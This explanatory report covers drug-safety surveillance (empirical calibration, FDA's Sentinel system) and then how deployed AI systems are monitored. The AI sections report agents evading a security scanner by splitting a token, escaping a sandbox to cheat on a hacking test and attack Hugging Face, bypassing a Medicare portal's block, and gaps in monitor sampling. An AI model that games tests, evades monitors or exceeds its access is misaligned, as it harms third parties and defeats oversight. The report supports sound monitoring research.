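One version of the self-controlled case series had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98 in all four databases, far above the scores in OMOP's experiments. Part of the difference probably comes from the simulated harms, which unrecorded confounding cannot affect. For the same reason, the coverage figures for positive controls are likely to be somewhat too high, whereas the negative controls are subject to all the confounding in the real records.

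### What if the new drug's bias is different?

Calibration assumes that the bias in the new study comes from the same distribution as the bias in the controls. In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) objected that nobody knows how often this is true. Doctors may prescribe a newly approved drug to different patients from those who take the older drugs used as controls. In one of their simulations, the controls had an average odds ratio of 3, while the study of interest had almost no bias. An analyst who calibrated that study would dismiss a real tripling of risk as typical error. They found that mild violations of the assumption made the test too conservative and extreme ones could produce too many false alarms. In both simulations and real health records, calibration substantially increased the share of real effects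 that the test missed. They considered routine use premature and preferred to report chance error and systematic error separately.

Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016), in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, replied that no sensible researcher would continue with an analysis that gave an odds ratio of 3 for every harmless drug. Real controls vary much more, and a wide spread is likely to include the new study's bias. For a new drug, analysts can also pair the same drug with other outcomes as controls, which removes the difference between old and new drugs.

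Schuemie and colleagues' main evidence is a test that leaves out one control at a time, calibrates it with the others and counts how many remain significant, which is usually close to 5%. This shows that the controls can be used to calibrate each other, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence for pairs outside the set. They also expect any failure to make the calibrated p-value too large, which is not much comfort to a safety regulator because it can hide a harm.

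The two sides agree on the facts about missed harms but disagree about the cause. Schuemie's team compared celecoxib with diclofenac without adjusting for differences between patients. After calibration, no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant, whatever the sample size. When they matched patients on propensity scores, the negative controls showed little bias, and calibration hardly changed the p-values. They conclude that the lost power reflects a weak design, which was not visible from the ordinary p-value. This is a good argument for running negative controls in every study, but a weaker one for relying on the calibrated p-value alone. An analyst who publishes m, s and both p-values gives readers what each side asks for.

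The choice of controls remains the weakest point of empirical calibration. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, a simulation study, found that the method worked best against unmeasured confounding and helped less when the controls were unsuitable. Mislabelled controls, like those critics found in OMOP's set, can make real harms especially hard to detect. In a study with no average bias and an s of 0.1, any relative risk above 1.22 would be significant with unlimited data. If 17% of the study's negative controls actually double the risk, m rises to about 0.12, s rises to about 0.28, and the threshold becomes 1.94, so a new harm that roughly doubled the risk would be hard to detect.

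Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, proposes fitting two groups of controls, a large valid one and a smaller one that may be invalid. But a control can have an extreme estimate either because the drug really causes the outcome or because the analysis is badly confounded. Discounting the control is right in the first case, but in the second it makes the study look more reliable than it is.

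### Calibration while data accumulate

Systematic error matters more as cases accumulate and chance error shrinks. The next table applies the earlier values, m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, to a single test at the usual 5% level. The number of cases is approximate and assumes analysts know the expected number exactly.

| Cases after vaccination | Standard error | Harmless vaccines flagged as harmful, uncalibrated | Smallest relative risk flagged, uncalibrated | Smallest relative risk flagged, calibrated |
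|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% | 2.66 | 3.18 |
| 44 | 0.15 | 22% | 1.34 | 1.80 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 50% | 1.10 | 1.66 |

Calibration would keep the false alarm rate at 2.5% in every row. Without it, analysts with 400 cases would flag half of all harmless vaccines. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* reports a similar problem. The typical bias was only about 6%, yet 10 of the 22 negative controls were significant at a strict threshold of 0.00625 before calibration, and none were afterward.

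MaxSPRT, the test that vaccine programmes use for repeated looks at the data, corrects only for chance. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, combined it with calibration by changing how analysts set the critical value. Analysts simulate many harmless vaccines. At each look, the simulation draws a bias from the distribution fitted to the negative controls, multiplies the expected number of cases by that bias and uses the result to generate a case count. The critical value is the level that the highest test statistic exceeds in only 5% of the simulations. Analysts recalculate it at every look because the negative controls also accumulate data.

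The team tried this on American health records from the 2009–2010 H1N1 influenza season, checking the data monthly for 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. One design compared rates in the 28 days after vaccination with rates from the previous year, and the other was a self-controlled case series. The team measured the share of the 93 outcomes that produced a false alarm under each design.

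| Correction | Historical rates | Self-controlled case series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With historical rates, calibration removed more false alarms than MaxSPRT did. This fits the Vaccine Safety Datalink's experience that chance explained few of its false signals. The percentages match counts out of all 93 outcomes, including some with too few cases to give an estimate, so the rates among outcomes that could have raised an alarm were probably higher. The self-controlled design had almost no bias to correct here, but the same type of design doubled the apparent risk of bleeding in the 2014 experiment. Analysts therefore have to measure m and s again for each new question and database.

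FDA funded this work through its Biologics Effectiveness and Safety (BEST) Initiative, the part of the Sentinel Initiative that covers vaccines and other biological products. The H1N1 test could not show how many real harms the combined method would miss, because it included no positive controls. Well-established vaccine harms are rare, and nobody knows their exact size. When Schuemie and colleagues simulated biased data, calibration often increased the number of missed harms. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, which compared several designs and vaccines using simulated harms in real records, reports the same trade-off.

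## What has Sentinel changed in drug regulation, and what can it not study?

Under the 2007 Act, what Sentinel can study affects who has to investigate a suspected harm. The Act required FDA to build an Active Risk Identification and Analysis (ARIA) system. FDA meets this requirement with Sentinel's standard analysis programs and its database, which consists mostly of insurance claims.

### When a company has to run the study

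Suppose FDA is about to approve a drug that its reviewers suspect of causing serious infections. FDA can order the manufacturer to study that risk only if it finds that spontaneous reports and ARIA will not be sufficient to assess it. If ARIA is sufficient, FDA runs the study itself. Otherwise, it may order the manufacturer to do an observational study. It can order a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough either.

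FDA staff consider whether ARIA can identify the right patients, the drug and its comparator, the outcome, and the patient characteristics needed to control confounding. They also check that Sentinel's programs can do the analysis. Finding ARIA sufficient means judging that the data suit the question, and does not require anyone to have measured how often the chosen method gives the wrong answer.

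According to the Sentinel Operations Center, by the end of 2024 FDA had found ARIA sufficient to assess 26 serious risks of 11 drugs, for which it might otherwise have ordered company studies. It had finished assessing 16 of these risks, but eight of them concerned one product, an alcohol injection that cardiologists use to destroy thickened heart muscle.

These assessments can take years. FDA approved ustekinumab for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, in September 2016 and chose ARIA to study serious infections in these patients. The agency finished the study about seven years later and concluded that the existing warning was adequate.

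### The record since 2016

In December 2025, FDA told drug-company representatives that Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016. The agency credited the system with contributing to 12 label changes, four public safety communications, eight reviews of drug applications and one product withdrawal. The meeting minutes do not include the withdrawn product's name. The Sentinel Operations Center also counts one withdrawal for 2022 to 2024, presumably the same one.

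Counting studies shows Sentinel's influence more clearly than counting analyses. Dividing 12 label changes by 784 analyses understates that influence, because one study can include several analyses and many analyses only describe who takes a drug. FDA publicly disclosed 119 drug studies in ARIA between 2016 and 2024 and reported 87 as complete. The most common result, in 27 studies, was reassurance that FDA did not need to act. Ten studies informed label changes, and seven supported monitoring for new signals.

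One label change began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while taking nadolol, a beta blocker, for a haemangioma (a growth of blood vessels). To judge the scale of the problem, FDA used Sentinel to find out how often children received beta blockers, for what conditions, and how often they developed low blood sugar. The agency combined the results with spontaneous reports, published cases and poison-centre data, then added a warning to the labels of all beta blockers.

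Sentinel has also helped FDA remove restrictions. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment, can severely reduce a type of white blood cell. From 2015, a safety programme required doctors to document regular blood tests. FDA used Sentinel to examine how well patients and doctors followed the testing rules and how often the blood disorder occurred. In November 2024, FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation requirement was unnecessary for safe use. The programme ended in June 2025.

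### Why these counts are not error rates

The ten label changes and 27 reassurances do not show how often Sentinel was right. Calculating its sensitivity would require knowing how many of the suspected harms were real, including those the studies missed.

Suppose all ten label changes described real harms. Sensitivity across these 37 studies would be 100% if none of the 27 reassuring studies had missed a harm, and 50% if ten of them had. FDA would have published the same counts in either case.

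Specificity has the same problem, since a label change does not prove that the drug caused the harm. FDA also bases its decisions on several kinds of evidence, so a correct decision may follow a misleading Sentinel result. Measuring Sentinel's error rates would require running its usual designs on positive and negative controls, as OMOP did, or checking its past conclusions against later trials.

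### Why ARIA so often falls short

Between 2016 and 2024, FDA found ARIA insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns, or 57.5%. From 2016 to 2021, the share was 88% for concerns that arose before approval. That figure may partly reflect FDA's record-keeping, because the agency generally documents the reasons for insufficiency only when it orders a company study, and it issues most of these orders at approval.

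The Sentinel Operations Center gives counts of the reasons from 2022 to 2024. The counts exclude concerns about unexpected outcomes of pregnancy, and one concern can have several reasons.

| Reason ARIA was insufficient | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Lacked structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Codes could not identify a condition adequately | 43 |
| No validated algorithm for identifying a condition | 25 |
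| Required information from doctors' notes | 25 |
| Patients were not observable for long enough | 25 |
| Required a link to another data source | 21 |
| Could not identify non-prescription medicines | 9 |
| Too few patients or events | 3 |
| Lacked enough hospital data | 2 |
| Analysis tools could not do the work | 1 |

The most common problem is missing clinical detail. A bill may show that a patient had a liver test but not the result, so an analyst cannot tell whether a drug caused a mild rise in liver enzymes. The linked health-record network fills some of these gaps but covers far fewer people.

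Better algorithms would solve only part of the coding problem. Researchers can validate a rule for a condition that doctors code consistently, but no rule can recover a distinction that the codes don't make. About half of the concerns in which codes could not define the outcome also had another obstacle to measuring it, so a validation study would not necessarily make ARIA sufficient for those.

Long-term outcomes are difficult to study because patients change insurers. Most of the safety concerns for which Sentinel had too little observation time involved cancer. Deaths outside hospital are also easy to miss because they may not generate a bill. Sentinel linked its Medicare and Medicaid data to the National Death Index in 2024, which should help with studies of fatal heart attacks and strokes.

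ARIA was most likely to be sufficient for studying blood clots, according to *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk* (2023). Analysts can identify clots from claims with a high positive predictive value and do not need additional clinical information to confirm them.

#### Pregnancy and new drugs

From 2016 to 2021, FDA most often found Sentinel insufficient for studying harm to a pregnancy or fetus, followed by cancer and death. To study harm in pregnancy, an analyst has to link the mother's prescriptions to the baby's records and estimate when the pregnancy began. FDA also often wants to look for any birth defect rather than one chosen in advance, which Sentinel's tools originally could not do. They now include TreeScan, but FDA is still testing how well such searches work for pregnancy.

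Sentinel has linked 11.8 million deliveries to the mothers' records, but even that can be too few to study a rarely used drug. If the drug was taken in 1 in 10,000 of these pregnancies, 1,180 would be exposed. A birth defect that normally affects 1 baby in 1,000 would occur about once among them, so even a doubled risk would be nearly impossible to detect.

A shortage of users is a bigger obstacle than the three cases in the table suggest, because it often delays a study instead of leading FDA to find ARIA insufficient. FDA can find ARIA sufficient in principle and then wait for enough people to take the drug. Of the 12 drugs with ARIA studies planned at approval that were active in 2022 to 2024, seven were still being monitored for uptake.

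### Rotavirus vaccine and a very rare harm

The first rotavirus vaccine sold in the United States left the market in 1999 because it could cause intussusception, in which one part of an infant's bowel slides into another. The manufacturer of a later vaccine, RotaTeq, tested it against placebo in about 70,000 infants and found no clear increase in intussusception. But a trial of that size could miss a much smaller risk.

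Mini-Sentinel, the pilot programme, looked for one using insurance claims covering about half a million first doses. Yih and colleagues (2014) confirmed cases from medical charts and compared the weeks just after vaccination with later weeks in the same infants. They estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, there would be seven or eight extra cases among half a million infants, but about half a case among the 35,000 vaccinated in the trial.

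FDA added the finding to the vaccine's label in 2013. This is a strong example of what a large database can contribute, because the outcome is sudden, charts can confirm it, and each infant serves as their own comparison. The finding was not unexpected, because the earlier vaccine had given researchers a reason to look and Australian studies had already reported an increased risk with the newer ones.

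### Dabigatran and a misleading comparison

FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin for people with an irregular heartbeat. The agency then received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran. Doctors had known about warfarin's bleeding risk for decades and had less reason to report each case, so report counts could not show which drug was safer.

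The FDA used Mini-Sentinel to compare people starting dabigatran with people starting warfarin. In 2012 it announced that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran, and it left its advice to doctors unchanged. The analysis was unadjusted, and it made dabigatran appear to cut digestive bleeding by more than half. Schuemie and colleagues later repeated the analysis on negative controls.

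The people starting warfarin may have been older or had weaker kidneys. The result for digestive bleeding was also open to doubt because dabigatran's main trial had found more of it with the standard dose than with warfarin.

David Graham and his colleagues later used propensity scores to compare dabigatran with warfarin in Medicare patients. They found more digestive bleeding with dabigatran but less bleeding in the brain. The first analysis had therefore got the direction of the difference right for brain bleeding but wrong for digestive bleeding.

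The early comparison addressed a flaw in the spontaneous reports, and speed mattered because many people were starting the drug. But it could not support a reassuring conclusion about digestive bleeding.

### GLP-1 drugs and an outcome that claims only partly record

In 2023, FDA opened a safety signal for intentional self-harm with GLP-1 drugs and used Sentinel to evaluate it. These drugs, which include semaglutide, are used for diabetes and weight loss. Opening a signal means the agency thought the question was worth investigating, not that the drugs cause self-harm.

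Insurance claims record self-harm when it leads to treatment that an insurer pays for. They seldom record suicidal thoughts, and they can miss a suicide outside hospital. They also miss people who pay for a GLP-1 drug themselves, as is common when it is used for weight loss. Comparing GLP-1 users with people who take another diabetes drug can reduce differences between the groups, but the result may not apply to people without diabetes who take a GLP-1 drug to lose weight. A finding of no difference would be more reassuring about treated self-harm in people with diabetes than about suicidal thoughts in everyone who uses these drugs.

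### Has Sentinel found any harm first?

The public record contains no established case in which Sentinel was the first to detect a harm that FDA later confirmed. Suspicion about rotavirus vaccines came from an earlier vaccine, suspicion about dabigatran from spontaneous reports, and suspicion about beta blockers from a published case. FDA has closed both TreeScan alerts that it formally investigated.

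The Sentinel Operations Center lists three risks that FDA identified during ARIA studies rather than at approval: heart attacks with the alcohol injection, and reduced vision and raised eye pressure with a steroid implant for the sinuses. FDA has completed assessments of all three, but a risk's inclusion on the list does not mean that the product caused the harm.

Sentinel's lack of confirmed first detections doesn't show that it is poor at finding new harms. FDA began routine searches for them only after its 2022 pilots. Most earlier Sentinel studies tested existing suspicions, so they had little chance of finding anything unexpected.

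### Are reassurance and avoided studies a success?

Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg doubted that electronic health data could be a primary source for drug-safety decisions. In *Electronic Health Data for Postmarket Surveillance* (2015), they pointed to unsuitable billing codes, conflicting results from similar databases and biased methods. They also argued that when a study found no risk, there was no accepted standard for deciding whether the drug was safe or the study could not have detected the harm.

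FDA treats reassuring results as useful, and they can be, as with the wakefulness-promoting drugs armodafinil and modafinil. In 2019 a pregnancy registry suggested a higher rate of heart defects in exposed babies, but it included few pregnancies and compared them with babies from a separate programme in Atlanta. Two ARIA analyses in 2019 and 2020 found no association. FDA examined other birth defects in 2022 and also found no association, although it was still reviewing that result in September 2025. Without a larger study, doctors would have had only the registry's weak evidence.

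The reassurance such a study provides depends on the size of the harm it could have detected. A confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.1 rules out a doubled risk if bias is small, but an interval of 0.5 to 3 does not. Moore and Furberg's objection would be weaker if FDA published, with every reassuring result, the confidence interval and the same analysis run on negative controls.

Sentinel also saves effort by replacing some company studies, because FDA can reuse data and programs instead of requiring each manufacturer to start again. Of the safety concerns that ARIA handled from 2016 to 2021, FDA was assessing 22 in place of a company study, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*. The answers are not necessarily better or faster than those from company studies, and there is no published comparison of the two.

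Outsiders can check some of this work because FDA posts the results of all ARIA analyses, along with the code for those that estimate a drug's effect. Following a concern from first suspicion to final decision is harder because no central public database covers all safety concerns, the terminology varies between documents, and FDA has redacted 31 of the 579 concerns. In one entry from 2023, for example, FDA names hormonal contraceptives but conceals the suspected harm.

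Drug companies have asked similar questions in their talks with FDA about the user fees they pay to help fund its work. In December 2025 they said they had expected ARIA to be sufficient more often as Sentinel matured, which would spare them some required studies. They also asked FDA for more transparency about these decisions, wider access to Sentinel data and a breakdown of spending by year and source. FDA attributed most findings of insufficiency to the limits of claims data and gaps in methods, and said that linked health records could solve many of these problems. It later said parts of the companies' proposal were not feasible.

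### The proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032

The current user-fee law expires at the end of September 2027. FDA confirmed in May 2026 that it had finished negotiating a replacement with the industry. On 14 August it asked for public comments on the proposed commitments, which would run from October 2027 to September 2032. Comments are due by 16 October 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). FDA must then send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

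The agreement would maintain Sentinel rather than expand it. FDA would continue to invest in data, tools and reviewer training for Sentinel 3.0 and would publish a simpler annual report. Agency staff and drug companies would hold technical meetings twice a year, though the companies had asked for quarterly meetings.

The agreement would also include work on ways for companies to propose a safety study before approval. In January 2026, negotiators discussed voluntary "concept briefs", short outlines that would let FDA identify an unacceptable design before the company wrote a full protocol. These changes could shorten the delay when ARIA is insufficient, but they would not make ARIA sufficient for more safety concerns.

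Two projects that address Sentinel's weaknesses will lose their dedicated funding. The current agreement provides $14 million for pregnancy safety and $2.25 million for work on negative controls. FDA did not request more for either project because it expects to finish both by September 2027. It has promised to use the pregnancy results to set a standard process for deciding when a drug needs a pregnancy study and what kind.

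At a meeting in April 2026, patient and consumer groups objected that independent researchers would be excluded from the technical meetings. They also criticised the wider agreement for lacking measures of whether user fees lead to safer drugs. FDA's summary of the Sentinel commitments mentions simplified metrics but no target for missed harms or false alarms.

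## How well does monitoring of deployed AI systems work today?

Developers and regulators look for faults in AI systems the same way drug regulators look for side effects, by waiting for someone to report a problem or by searching records. For AI systems, these records are transcripts of what people asked, what the system answered and any actions it took. Actions matter most for agents, which are AI systems that can browse the web, run programs and use other software for hours without a person approving each step.

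### What incident reports capture

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather accounts of harm from AI, largely from news stories. They include a harm only if someone notices it, suspects an AI system and says so publicly. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved. Like spontaneous reports on drugs, these collections lack a denominator, so the number of entries does not show how often harm occurs.

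Developers also publish cases of misuse they find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people who misused the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. These case studies help explain how misuse happens, but because they are only a selection, they cannot show how common it is or how much Anthropic missed.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will normally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. But the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National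 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover an AI agent that breaks into a computer without injuring anyone. OpenAI has asked California to also require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained and tested, according to its *Pacing our model development*.

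Both 15-day limits start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that takes six months to notice a problem can still report it on time.

### How developers search their own records

Anthropic's Clio summarises what people use Claude for without requiring staff to read their conversations. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the process, a language model writes a short description of each request, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model then grades each group's summary from 1 to 5 for privacy. Clio also discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 chats.

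Clio discards small groups to protect privacy, but this can hide rare harms. If 40 people among millions asked for help with the same unusual crime, their group could disappear from the results. This makes Clio better at describing common uses than at finding isolated dangerous ones.

Developers use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and possibly dangerous, to catch individual cases. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists classifiers, fixed rules and content review among its ways of detecting misuse. For agents, developers also use monitors, AI models that read an agent's transcript and flag suspicious behaviour for staff to examine.

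According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, Anthropic runs two monitors over its internal traffic and samples different kinds of traffic at different rates. A monitor that checks one transcript in ten will miss about 90% of the harmful acts that each appear in a single transcript, even if it correctly classifies every transcript it checks.

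A wrong setting can also remove records from review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that switched off both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the logging that would have sent them for review. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from authorised attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. Reading flagged transcripts does not reveal how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

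### Monitoring an agent's whole course of action

A harmful plan can consist of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of an internal model that was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the model because its code contained a password-like token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran.

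OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who decides whether it continues. To test it, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of internal sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity.

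OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions, the share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or the false-positive rate. It notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay, so a session could end without harm because the model behaved differently, not because the monitor worked. False alarms evidently occurred, since OpenAI says it has been tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

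OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI could not have reported a circumvention that both the monitor and users missed.

### Which accuracy figures have developers published?

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, examines how companies test their monitoring of agents used by their own staff. It concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of this monitoring from the published information. The researchers knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything on it.

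Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a rogue agent might take. It reports the share of these the monitors flag, a form of sensitivity. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and Anthropic does not report how many attacks reach a reviewer. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks, the filters kept 70% of those and reviewers recognised 80% of the attacks they read, the system would catch about half of all attacks.

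OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The same doubt would apply to a drug-safety method that found every side effect already listed on a label.

These are the main results from developers' own tests.

| Monitor | Test cases | Who labelled them | Published result |
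|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal agents | Synthetic attacks | Anthropic, by writing them | Sensitivity for the first stage only |
| OpenAI, internal agents | Transcripts that employees had flagged | Employees | All flagged, but only for cases people had noticed |
| OpenAI, whole sequences of actions | A small set of replayed sessions | OpenAI | Neither sensitivity nor false-positive rate |
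| OpenAI, automatic review of risky actions | Runs from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | "Most" dangerous actions flagged in each run, with neither rate |
| OpenAI, expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning | The same attack, in hindsight | OpenAI | Staff alerted over a day before the breach, with neither rate |

Other published error rates measure how often a model gives bad answers, not how well a monitor catches them. For example, the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports how often the model gave unacceptable answers to prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI cautions that these rates do not represent ordinary use.

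OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut an agent's tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold in a hacking test. If that result holds in ordinary use, monitors will have fewer attacks to detect, but the result does not show what share of the remaining attacks they would catch.

Independent evaluators have begun to examine monitoring directly. In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment covered monitoring as well as the models' abilities and behaviour. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. This conclusion is a judgement about risk and does not measure how often monitoring misses problems.

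### Eight weeks of warnings before OpenAI traced an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, by finding the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board.

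OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using such a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

On 5 July another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

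Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found that they held stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI thus connected its agents to the breach nine days after the attack began, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after its team's sighting in late May.

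The security tools had therefore detected part of the problem before the attack. The larger failure was in interpreting and acting on the alerts. Similarly, FDA and Merck had evidence about rofecoxib years before its withdrawal. Measuring a monitor's sensitivity would not reveal this failure, because the June alert would count as a successful detection.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. It expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule could shorten delays, but the burden it creates depends on the monitor's false-positive rate, which is unpublished. If the monitor reviewed a million runs a day and wrongly raised a severe alert on 1 in 10,000, staff would have to resolve 100 false alarms a day.

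OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach is also limited evidence. The company made the claim after studying the incident and improving its searches for that kind of behaviour, and a known attack in old records is easier to detect than an unfamiliar one.

### Incidents that took months to find

OpenAI found an older intrusion while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June, an agent in training was looking for information about Australian health spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, a government portal for Medicare statistics blocked its request, and the agent got around the restriction and reached non-public files. Officials said the portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient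 records.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, and notified Australia almost four weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. A 15-day reporting rule could have shortened only the delay between discovery and notification. The portal's operators had not noticed the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

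Anthropic ran a much larger search of its own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search that selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review. The search did not find a January incident until August.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found its AI's role | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
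| Intrusion into the Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | About 8 weeks |
| Incident found in Anthropic's search | January | August | At least 6 months |

Both OpenAI incidents happened during training or testing, so they are weak evidence about how well the company monitors its public products. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the hacking tests, and says its product safeguards would have flagged the activity. But its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than on research runs like these. The delays are therefore better evidence of gaps in coverage than of how accurately a monitor classifies the transcripts it processes.

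### Why known incidents cannot give a miss rate

A list of known incidents, like Sentinel's published counts, leaves out those that monitoring missed. A developer whose monitoring found four incidents in a year would have a miss rate of 20% if it had missed one other and 90% if it had missed 36 others.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look, so a company that searches carefully can appear to have a worse record than one that does not search. For example, OpenAI found the June intrusion because the July attack prompted a review, so the discovery does not mean that its agents had become more dangerous.

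Known delays probably understate how long detection takes overall, because the incidents that take longest to detect are still missing from the count. If an agent broke into a system in September 2026 and its developer took eight months to notice, the incident would not enter the record until May 2027.

Outside investigators have not yet been able to fill this gap. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They could study one attack closely but could not estimate how many others there had been. METR wants investigators to be able to run classifiers over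 the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Algorithmovigilance in hospitals

Healthcare researchers already apply the drug-safety analogy to AI under the name algorithmovigilance. The physician Peter Embi proposed the term in 2021, modelling it on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety. It means evaluating and monitoring healthcare algorithms and preventing the harm they cause.

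In the United States, much of the software that reads scans or predicts illness legally counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must tell FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that could contribute to one if it happened again. FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE.

Device reports capture visible breakdowns better than gradual losses of accuracy. Suppose a program finds 90% of bleeds on brain scans, but only 80% after a hospital buys a new scanner. Among 200 patients with bleeds, it would miss 40 instead of 20. Each miss would look like the errors the program had always made, so no single case would give a doctor a clear reason to report a malfunction.

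A hospital could detect the change by comparing the program's results with later diagnoses. Researchers at the University of Michigan made such a comparison for a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported in 2021 that the alarm had missed most of the patients who developed sepsis. The comparison did not depend on anyone recognising and reporting each miss.

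Later diagnoses can also mislead. If doctors order fewer follow-up scans when the program finds no bleed, some missed bleeds will never enter the record, and the program will look more accurate than it is. Conversely, if doctors respond to a sepsis alarm early enough to prevent sepsis, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Developers of general-purpose chatbots usually have even less outcome data to check against, because a transcript rarely shows what a person did with the answer.

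## How could the error rates of AI monitoring be measured?

To measure how often an AI monitor is wrong, evaluators need cases with known answers, like those OMOP used for drugs. They have not yet agreed on a method. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that validated methods were only starting to emerge, and one workshop participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how many problems its agent monitor misses in open-ended real use, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

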